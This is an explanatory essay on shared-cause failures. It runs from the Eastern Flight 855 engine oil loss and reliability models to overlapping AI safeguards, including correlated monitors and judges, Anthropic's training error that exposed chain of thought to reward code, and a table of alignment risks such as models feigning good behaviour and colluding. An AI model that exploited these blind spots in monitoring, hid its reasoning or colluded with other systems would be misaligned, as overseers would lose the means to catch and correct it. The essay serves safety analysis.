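Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an instrument fault makes all three engines appear to have no oil on one flight in 100,000, a servicing error drains all three on one flight in a million, and three independent leaks drain them on one flight in a trillion. Suppose also that each of these would produce the same readings. Given those readings, the probability of each explanation is its rate divided by the combined rate of all the explanations considered. If we consider only the instrument fault and the independent leaks, the probability of leaks is about one in 10 million. If we add the servicing error, the probability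 that it drained the engines is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Suppose next that nine out of ten such instrument faults would show up at the circuit breaker. Finding the breaker in order then makes an instrument fault one-tenth as likely as before, relative to the other explanations.

| Explanation | Chance on any flight | Probability with two explanations | Probability with all three | Probability with all three, after the breaker check |
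|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument fault | 1 in 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 50% |
| One servicing error on all engines | 1 in a million | Not considered | 9% | 50% |
| Three independent leaks | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 million | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A crew who knew of the third explanation would now think it as likely as not that the engines really were out of oil, whereas a crew who compared only two explanations would still put the probability at about one in a million and keep looking for an electrical fault. The breaker check was a sensible test, but its result could hardly change their minds because the only alternative they were considering was so improbable.

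The 50% depends on the invented figures, but the contrast depends on them much less. If servicing errors of this kind were a hundred times rarer, the probability after the breaker check would be about 1%, still 10,000 times higher than the crew's two explanations would suggest.

How the gauges fell might also have helped. A leak lowers the reading over several minutes, while a loss of power would probably affect all the gauges on that supply at once. The flight engineer was busy with other tasks and did not see how they fell. The NTSB criticised him for twice going four or five minutes without looking at the engine instruments, which were at eye level in front of him. It also noted that if he expected the gauges to be wrong by up to 3 quarts, a reading of 15 could have meant only 12.

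The NTSB judged that the crew had been logical in suspecting the gauges and thought that most pilots would have done the same. Faulty gauges were fairly common, and no L-1011 had ever lost the oil from all its engines at once. The crew had only five or six minutes between seeing the zero readings and losing engine 3, and they were already on their way to Miami. The only alternative the NTSB saw was to shut down engine 3 when its warning light came on. This might have kept the engine fit to restart, as shutting down engine 2 had done, but the aircraft would then have depended on engine 1, which also showed no oil.

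The crew also did not know that earlier mistakes with chip detectors had led to engine shutdowns. Eastern had not sent its pilots the special training procedure of December 1981, and the NTSB listed their not knowing about the incidents among the reasons the crew suspected the gauges. If Eastern had told its pilots that engines sometimes lost oil after a detector change, and that mechanics changed all three detectors on the same night, the crew would have had reason to suspect the other two engines when the first warning came on, 50 miles from Nassau.

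## Estimating the chance that all engines fail together

Separate visits, complete kits and a reliable leak check reduce but do not eliminate the risk that one mistake will stop every engine. Multiplying the engines' failure rates does not measure the remaining risk, because it leaves out shared causes.

### The beta factor model

Reliability engineers often use the beta factor model, which brings shared causes into the calculation with one extra number. Let q be the probability that a particular engine fails during a flight, for any reason. Let β, the beta factor, be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause shared with the other engines. The probability of a shared failure is then βq, and the probability that an engine fails for a reason of its own is (1 − β)q. For an aircraft with n engines:

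P(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The first term has no exponent because a shared cause has to occur only once to stop all the engines. The second term is the usual product for independent failures, so it shrinks with every added engine. The sum is very slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if a shared cause occurs and all the engines also fail independently.

Suppose q is one in 10,000 and β is 5%. The shared term is then 5 in a million. The independent term is about 9 in a billion for a twin and less than one in a trillion for an aircraft with three engines, so the total is about 5 in a million for either aircraft. On a twin, the shared term exceeds the independent term once β is greater than q, which here means once more than one engine failure in 10,000 has a shared cause. More reliable engines lower that threshold, because a tenfold drop in q with β unchanged reduces the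 independent term for a twin a hundredfold but the shared term only tenfold.

The model assumes that a shared cause stops either every engine or none, although some maintenance errors have stopped two engines out of four. It also ignores when each engine fails. The same mistake on both engines may stop only one of them before the aircraft lands, as happened to the Dash 8 that diverted to Bristol. When β is used to estimate the chance of losing all power, it should include only the shared failures that stop every engine on the same flight.

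β describes an airline's way of working as much as its engines. Staggering lowers β but leaves q about the same.

### What Eastern's record implies

Eastern estimated that its staff had changed more than 100,000 chip detectors since October 1981. The NTSB lists 11 incidents of oil loss connected with the detectors between then and the accident. If each involved one engine, about one change in 9,000 went wrong. If mistakes were independent, the chance of a mistake on all three engines in one night's service would be that figure cubed, or about 1.3 in a trillion. The 100,000 changes amount to some 33,000 services of three engines each, so the chance of a triple mistake in any of them would be about 4 in 100 million, yet one occurred.

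The estimate of 100,000 changes is almost certainly too high, but correcting it does not make the assumption of independence plausible. If Eastern's 28 aircraft each flew seven hours a day and had the check every 22 hours, its mechanics made about 15,500 changes. That makes the error rate more than six times higher and raises the expected number of triple events to about 2 in a million.

These figures also give a rough value for β. The 11 incidents and the accident affected 14 engines, three of them in the shared event, so β is about 21%.

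That value depends heavily on which failures are counted. Only four of the 11 incidents involved missing seals, the fault on Flight 855. Counting just those four and the three engines on Flight 855 makes β three out of seven, or 43%. Counting those three engines and all 207 RB211 shutdowns at Eastern from September 1981 to April 1983 makes it about 1.4%. All three values are correct for the failures they cover, and anyone who uses a β has to pair it with a q for the same kind of failure.

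The NTSB's list is also incomplete. It does not give the number of engines affected in the four incidents, out of 11, in which the crew shut down no engine. If two engines leaked in one of those four, β is higher.

A bigger weakness is that the estimate rests on a single shared event. On 4 May 1983, the day before the accident, the same method would have given a β of zero. With one event in 19 months, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.025 to 5.6 events per 19 months. If we hold the single failures at 11, that range gives a β between 0.7% and 60%. The estimate also suffers from a selection effect, because people study Eastern's detectors because of the accident, and an airline with the same habits and better luck would have had no shared event to count. Eastern's record is therefore strong evidence that the failures were not independent, but very weak evidence for any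 particular β.

### A twin on a long flight

The FAA describes the premise of ETOPS as preventing diversions and protecting any that still happen. Reliable engines do both if they fail independently. For example, a twin-engine aircraft might fly for ten hours, never more than three hours from an airport, with engines that stop 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the rate the FAA originally wanted for 180-minute flights.

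Either engine may fail first, so the chance of a first failure is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 4 in 10,000. The other engine then has to run for up to three hours, and the chance that it stops in that time is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. The product, 2.4 in 100 million, replaces the second term of the beta factor formula because the second engine only has to last until the aircraft lands.

In the shared term, q is the chance that a given engine stops during the ten hours, which is 2 in 10,000. If β is only 1%, the shared term is 2 in a million, more than 80 times the independent term.

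| β | Double engine losses per 100 million flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 22 |
| 1% | About 200 |
| 10% | About 2,000 |

The two terms are equal when β is about 0.012%, or one shutdown in 8,300.

Experience suggests that a β of 1% is too high for modern ETOPS flights. At 1,000 such flights a day, roughly the traffic of 2004, that value would mean a double engine failure about every 16 months. The FAA counted ten multiple-engine failures from maintenance errors across all flying in about 25 years. So β was probably well below 1%, or the shutdown rate below 0.02, or both. By 2007 the FAA put the shutdown rate at 0.01 or lower. But even a β of 0.1% makes the shared term about eight times as large as the independent one.

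### How likely a mechanic is to repeat a mistake

Human reliability analysts estimate how often people make mistakes in safety-critical jobs. They approach the same problem by considering who did the work, which the beta factor does not show. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a handbook for the NRC, published as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. The analyst first estimates p, the probability of an error in a job taken by itself, then judges how strongly the job depends on the one before it and chooses one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the probability of a second error after a first.

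*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas in the second column below. The other columns use a p of 0.003, the handbook's general value for a slip or omission, and the same level of dependence from the first engine to the second as from the second to the third.

| Dependence | Probability of a second error | With p = 0.003 | Same error on three engines |
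|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.3% | 1 in 37 million |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 5.3% | 1 in 119,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 14.5% | 1 in 16,000 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 333 |

Moving from zero to low dependence makes the triple error about 300 times more likely. Swain and Guttmann thought the result for zero dependence unbelievable for most human work and advised analysts to choose the higher level when in doubt.

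Their guidance for choosing a level of dependence fits engine maintenance well. Dependence is higher when two jobs are closer in time and space, and when the people doing them are more similar in training, status and responsibility. It also varies with the type of error. Omissions often show complete dependence, because someone who treats two items as a single unit and forgets one will almost always forget the other. Complete dependence between two different people is unusual, but zero dependence is even less common.

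On a twin, these levels suggest three rather different risks:

- **The same technician does both engines.** For an omission such as missing seals, dependence is high or complete. Both engines are left without seals in one service out of 330 to 660.
- **A different technician does each engine.** Two people from one shift share training and habits, so low or moderate dependence is reasonable. The risk is one in 2,300 to 6,300.
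- **A different technician does each engine, with the same unsealed parts.** Dependence is close to complete, as it was on Flight 855, so the risk is again about one in 330.

An airline cannot know in advance which of the last two cases it is in. Suppose that one omission in ten happens because the stockroom issued unsealed parts for the whole aircraft, and every mechanic then makes the same mistake. In the other nine, dependence between mechanics is low. After an omission on the first engine, the chance of one on the second is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.053, or about 15%, nearly three times the figure for low dependence alone. With three engines and three mechanics, the chance that both of the other engines have the fault too is about 10%, nearly all of it due to the shared parts, compared with 0.3% without them.

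Waiting before rechecking work helps with some errors more than others. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a man checking his own tax return. He is likely to repeat a mistake if he redoes the sums at once in the same way, but if he does them afresh a day later, the second attempt is practically independent of the first. If the form contains an ambiguous instruction, however, he will probably misread it the same way both times.

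Swain and Guttmann also work through a case in which one mistake causes three others. A technician has to calibrate three setpoints, the readings at which instruments trigger a response, and has one chance in 100 of setting up the test equipment wrongly. If he does, he will miscalibrate the first setpoint. When the second also seems to need adjusting, he will become suspicious nine times out of ten and find his error. Otherwise he will miscalibrate the second and third as well. The chance of three wrong setpoints is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the three errors were independent, with a chance of one in 100 each, it would be one in a million.

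The technician in this example is protected because something looks odd the second time. In a more detailed version, Swain and Guttmann divide the errors into large and small ones, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the small ones, which do not look suspicious. The mechanic who serviced engines 1 and 3 on Flight 855 had no such cue.

### Shared maintenance errors in nuclear plants

Data on repeated maintenance errors come mostly from nuclear plants, which have many redundant instruments and valves and report their failures in detail. In *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, Samanta and Mitra (1981) used 111 errors that Rasmussen had found in US plant reports. Ninety-five affected one channel, meaning one of several parallel instruments or devices. Eleven affected two channels, two affected three, two affected four, and one affected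 17.

So about one error in seven hit more than one channel. If channels are counted instead, as engines were for Eastern, 53 of the 148 affected (36%) were hit by an error that also hit other channels. Without the error that hit 17 channels, the share is 27%. These shares are roughly similar to Eastern's 21%, but the reports do not show how many channels each person worked on, and someone who calibrated only one could not have repeated the mistake.

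In Samanta and Mitra's model, an error on one unit can raise the chance of errors on the units serviced after it, but not on those serviced before it. This effect ends once the person does a job correctly. A dependence factor, from 0 to 1, sets how much each error raises the chance of the next. With a basic error probability of one in 100 and a factor of 0.3, the chance of an error rises to 31% after one error, 51% after two and 66% after three.

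| Units | All fail, if errors are independent | All fail, with a dependence factor of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 630 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 960 |

At that level, redundancy has lost most of its benefit, and a fourth unit adds very little. The factors they fitted to the data were about 0.2 for two units, 0.3 for three and 0.4 for four. They admitted to taking considerable liberties with scarce data. They left out the error on 17 channels, adapted the same reports to systems of different sizes, and assumed the basic error rate of one in 100 because nobody had recorded how often people did the work correctly.

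They also found that if the dependence factor is above about 0.03, two units with an error probability of one in 1,000 are safer than three units with one in 100. Reducing mistakes on each unit can therefore improve safety more than adding a unit. Reducing mistakes also helps an airline with a fixed number of engines. In the beta factor formula, halving q reduces the shared term as much as halving β, so a clearer work card or fewer unnecessary detector changes can help as much as separating the jobs.

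In *A study on human errors related to NPP maintenance activities*, the Finnish researchers Pyy, Laakso and Reiman looked at the maintenance history of a whole plant, Olkiluoto, instead of selected reports. They went through about 4,400 maintenance records and event reports from 1992 to 1994 and picked out about 30 dependent failures to study their root causes in detail. Dividing 30 by 4,400 does not give a β, because the records cover maintenance in general and not only human errors. In *An analysis of maintenance failures at a nuclear power plant*, a further analysis of records from Olkiluoto, Pyy had the maintenance staff help interpret the records and found that instrumentation and electrical equipment were especially prone to human error.

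Laakso, Pyy and Reiman (1998) report in *Human errors related to maintenance and modifications* that most of the errors arose while the plant was shut down for refuelling, and that staff found only about half of them before the same shutdown ended. This matters for anyone who relies on tests before start-up. Modifications to the plant were a significant source of common cause failures. A refuelling shutdown resembles an aircraft's heavy maintenance, when the aircraft does not fly between jobs.

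Because each plant has few shared failures, countries also pool their records in the International Common Cause Data Exchange (ICDE). A Finnish thesis, *Inhimillisten virheiden todennäköisyyksien arviointi ydinvoimalaitoksen käyttökokemuksiin perustuen*, combines ICDE events with calibration histories and event reports from the Loviisa plant to estimate how often staff miscalibrate instruments or leave valves in the wrong position. It uses an empirical Bayes method, which starts with an estimate from a group of similar components and adjusts it using each component's own record. Airlines could pool data on repeated engine errors in the same way, but they would need to record how often mechanics did the same job on several engines without a mistake.

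### Borrowed and guessed values

Nobody has measured β for engine maintenance, so an analyst has to borrow a value from other equipment, such as valves in a power plant, or guess one. When Samanta and Mitra wrote, analysts commonly assumed that 10% of a unit's failures were shared, but Samanta and Mitra's results implied considerably more. A borrowed β can also be too high. The NRC acknowledges that uncertainties in its models may exaggerate the potential for common cause failure enough to affect decisions. One source of uncertainty is deciding which components are alike enough to belong in the same group.

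Swain and Guttmann called THERP's numbers interim values, chosen to give believable answers, and expected others to revise them. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. In Yang and Park's experiment, students operated a simulated reactor, and the researchers counted how often a failure in one action accompanied a failure in the next. They expressed the result on a scale from 0% for independence to 100% for complete dependence. THERP's low, moderate and high levels are 5%, 14% and 50% on this scale, while the eight pairs of actions they list ranged from about 20% to 100%.

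This is weak evidence that THERP may understate dependence. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. One estimate of 100% comes from a single trial. The list also contains only pairs that failed together at least once, so it could not show a pair with no dependence.

One reply to the objection is to collect better data. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search US plant reports for shared failures and enter them in a database, from which the NRC can estimate parameters for different kinds of equipment. Another reply is to replace the single β with something closer to the actual causes. The alpha factor method uses separate fractions for failures of one unit, two units, three units and so on, which avoids the all-or-nothing assumption. A newer version, which Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, also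 accounts for why the units failed. For human errors, the NRC now has a model in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the context of the next action. Methods of this kind suit maintenance better. An airline that gives each engine its own complete kit removes one cause of shared failure and leaves the others, and a general β from a table would not reflect that change.

But the conclusion about twin-engine aircraft does not depend on an accurate β. In the ten-hour example, shared causes account for most double failures if β is above 0.012%, which is far below all the estimates from Eastern and the nuclear plants. Leaving β out of the calculation is also a guess, because it is the same as setting β to zero.

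An airline cannot use its failure counts to prove that its β is low enough to ignore. If it has seen N engine failures and none was shared, it can say with 95% confidence only that β is below about 3/N. To get below 0.012%, it would need about 25,000 shutdowns without a shared one. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take nearly 1,600 years to accumulate that many if each engine shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. The airline therefore has to make the case for independence from the maintenance work itself, by tracing the people, parts, instructions and tests that the engines have in common.

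## Finding what several AI safeguards have in common

An AI developer that relies on several safeguards has to make the same kind of case that they are independent. It can begin by listing everything that went into each safeguard and marking whatever appears on more than one list.

### Tracing four safeguards to their sources

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to refuse harmful requests and has added three more safeguards: a monitor, an output classifier that blocks harmful answers, and a grader that scores the assistant's answers in safety tests before each release. The assistant and the three added safeguards all come from one base model.

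For each safeguard, the developer lists the base model, the training data, the written policy that defines harmful behaviour, the reward signal, the training code and the tests, then compares the four lists. The table shows what the developer might find, with the nearest equivalent on Flight 855.

| Pipeline step | What the safeguards share | Equivalent on Flight 855 | How one mistake could reach all four |
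|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and data | One base model and one collection of harmful requests | The part: three detectors from one stockroom, all without seals | None of them learns to recognise a kind of harm that the collection leaves out |
| Written policy | One definition of harm | The work card | A gap in the definition becomes a gap in every safeguard |
| Reward signal and training code | One scoring model and one program that applies its scores | The person: mechanics with the same wrong belief about the seals | A wrong score or a bug teaches each of them the same wrong lesson |
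| Tests | One set of test cases | The leak check: 10 seconds of motoring on every engine | All four pass, because no test case contains the fault |

For example, the policy might describe fraud as deceiving strangers and not mention a carer who empties an elderly relative's bank account. The people who label the training data follow the policy, so when such a carer asks for help with a letter to the bank, they mark the request as harmless. The assistant learns to write the letter, the monitor and the classifier learn to let it through, and the grader gives the answer full marks.

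The first comparison will not find everything, because two entries can look different and still have the same origin. The monitor and the classifier might use separate data sets labelled by the same model. The developer therefore has to find out where each entry came from, and where that source came from. It also has to look for safeguards that affect each other. If the monitor's scores decide which conversations the assistant trains on, the assistant can end up missing the same problems the monitor misses.

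Safeguards at real AI developers share steps in this way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company trained and tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small set of customers in April 2026. Anthropic used other Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was the main monitor of Mythos Preview's use inside the company. Mythos Preview also trained on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had trained on transcripts from still earlier ones.

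### Models that give the same wrong answers

A list of shared steps shows where one mistake could affect several safeguards, but not how often that happens. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One collection had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

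In the larger collection, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of this came from shared origins. In the larger collection, two models of average accuracy still agreed about 40% of the time when they had different developers and architectures (network designs). Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Shared origins therefore make errors more alike, but most of the agreement occurred without them. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

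Tracing the origins of AI models can help predict which ones will make the same mistakes, but it can miss some pairs. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as their history would suggest. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A developer who bought safeguards from two companies could miss such a link.

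This measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so someone assessing safeguards can't use it to find how often both go wrong at once, which is what lets a harmful request through.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that directly. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli calculated the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of models, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

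effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Using models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different companies and 0.44 for pairs from the same company, though the panel contained only two same-company pairs. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

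People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Those estimates are probably too high, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing answers at random for each item, which removes any habit that two particular people share.

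### Safeguards that miss the same cases

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) contains the measurement closest to the developer's problem. An AI agent that can use software tools might delete a company's database or publish a password, so some developers check each action before it runs. Yang tested such checks on 560 actions that they should block. Some checks were language models acting as judges. Another was a layer of 174 rules that search the action for particular text patterns and use no model.

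| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. That matches the "high" level of dependence that Swain and Guttmann proposed for human errors. The rules missed about 12% of the actions that the judge missed, close to their usual miss rate.

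The rules had an advantage because their makers had tuned them on some of these actions and added more rules after seeing which others they missed. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of actions from a field they did not target, so a check can be nearly independent of the others and still be weak. Yang also did not test the checks against an attacker who adapts to them, so the figures apply only to ordinary cases.

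One of Yang's results shows why a safeguard's own score is a poor guide to its value. Adding a pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats referring an action to a human as a miss. But every panel of three judges had already caught all the actions that the new rules caught, so the combination was no safer on these cases.

Two checks can miss the same action because it is hard to recognise, just as mechanics at two airlines might both fail to see a part in a dark recess, so the judges' overlap does not prove that a shared origin caused it. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the association between safeguards around a single model to difficulty, which leaves the effect of the shared model unproven.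 Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

The cause doesn't affect an estimate of the present risk, since 5.2% of harmful actions get past both judges either way. But it matters a great deal to a developer who plans to reduce the risk by changing the base model, because the same cases may be hard for a new model too.

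### One specification for 48 programs

The written policy is harder to study, because developers rarely train several models on different policies and compare them. An experiment on software gives some idea of the effect a shared document can have. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They gave the original specification to five of these systems, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a first test.

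Each of the 48 programs then ran on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they checked the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary to contain them.

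This resembles several mechanics misreading one work card, although the card may not have been at fault. Ron and colleagues traced the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the circle seems to have been one of the difficult parts. The specification was more clearly ambiguous about an angle, which it allowed programmers to compute in two ways that gave different results when rounding mattered.

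Using a different coding system helped a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Redundancy still reduced failures. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. These averages exaggerate the gain, because one program failed 10,469 times and any two better ones could outvote it. The share with no failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups of three.

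### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Cloud and colleagues told one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

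The teacher and the student shared a base model, as the assistant and its three companions do. If the assistant generates training data for the monitor, it could pass on an unwanted trait even after the developer has removed every visible sign of that trait from the data. A developer tracing the data therefore has to record which model produced it as well as what it contains.

There is still little evidence for this route. The student only sometimes acquired a liking for cats, which is very different from a failure to recognise harm. The 2026 paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. If that is right, the danger depends on how a developer trains its safeguards as well as on the base model they share.

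### A training error that reached three models

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview also discloses a mistake in shared training code. Models like Mythos Preview write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that text for signs of harmful intent. The text is less useful for this if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good, so Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning hidden from the code that calculates rewards.

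A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and mathematics. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic does not give the share of episodes for either model.

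Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models. It thinks it plausible that Mythos Preview became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing the steps down. The company judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk in a model of this ability, but that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

This is the nearest AI counterpart to the missing seals. One fault in a common process reached three models, and two of them were supposed to back each other up, because Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos Preview. But nobody has shown that either model failed as a result. The error might also matter less in Opus 4.6, whose task was to read the other model's reasoning, than in Mythos Preview.

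Anthropic had an earlier warning, when a separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than one sample in 10,000, near the end of training. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research points this out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the usual term for written reasoning). Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process when it discovered that error, which is much the same criticism that the NTSB made of Eastern.

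Redwood speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It suggests that reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received could have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples contain the fault, the chance that none of 100 random samples contains it is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most one chance in 100 of finding the smaller error. Redwood notes that the audit also depends on a reader who knows that the reasoning should not be there.

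### Graders that share the faults they grade

A grader from the same pipeline as the model it tests can hide a fault the two share. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own company most. This happens because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it gave the same one.

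Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this bias more closely. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is:

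CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the probability that two independent models, as accurate as these two, would choose the same option. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

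Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

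A developer who used that judge to compare two assistants would have chosen the worse one. The test gives a reassuring result whether or not the fault is present, as motoring an engine for 10 seconds does.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers, grouped by accuracy, and found that the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. They did not establish why, although a preliminary analysis suggested that question difficulty explained little of the trend. Their models are now old, but the mistakes of Yang's much newer judges also overlapped heavily.

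A grader related to the model it assesses can still be useful. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling and other methods that did not rely on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign that the graders had deliberately protected Mythos Preview.

### Overlap that rests on argument

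Other work infers shared failures from how developers build their systems, rather than counting them. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, apply the reasoning they would use for an aircraft or a power plant. They argue that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that safeguards adapted from the same model may inherit its weaknesses. They are especially wary of a safety case that relies on one AI system to show that another is safe. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that if one model writes, defends and tests the same code, a flaw it fails to recognize can pass through all three stages.

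These arguments give a developer good reasons to investigate, but no number to use in a calculation. They are also less informative about safeguards from different companies, even though those in Kohli's panel shared almost as many errors as related ones did.

The most systematic argument of this kind is that of Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They took seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

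- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with a model that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.
- Debate sets two models to argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the internal patterns that go with a concept such as honesty and adjusts them.
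- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results.

For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions would create "a non-negligible chance" that it fails.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
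|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
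| Training on a narrow harmful task spoils behaviour in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the fact that all three take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on feedback. These three techniques also cost developers the least. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but would cost far more. Debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses, though both depend on good behaviour carrying over safely to new situations.

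Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and the evidence behind the entries varies. The entry for RLHF and narrow harmful training rests on an experiment in which models trained with RLHF began to behave badly in general after further training on insecure code. They infer the corresponding entry for RLAIF from its similarity to RLHF. For debate and extreme abilities, they offer the analogy that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans. Their text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to both deception and collusion, which doesn't match their table.

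Even if every entry is right, the table does not show how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. A "Yes" could mean a 5% chance of failure or a 90% chance, and two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety testing. It covers only one of the four safeguards on the developer's list, the assistant's training to refuse, so the developer would have to work out its own entries for the monitor, the classifier and the grader.

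## Applying the maintenance rules to AI safeguards

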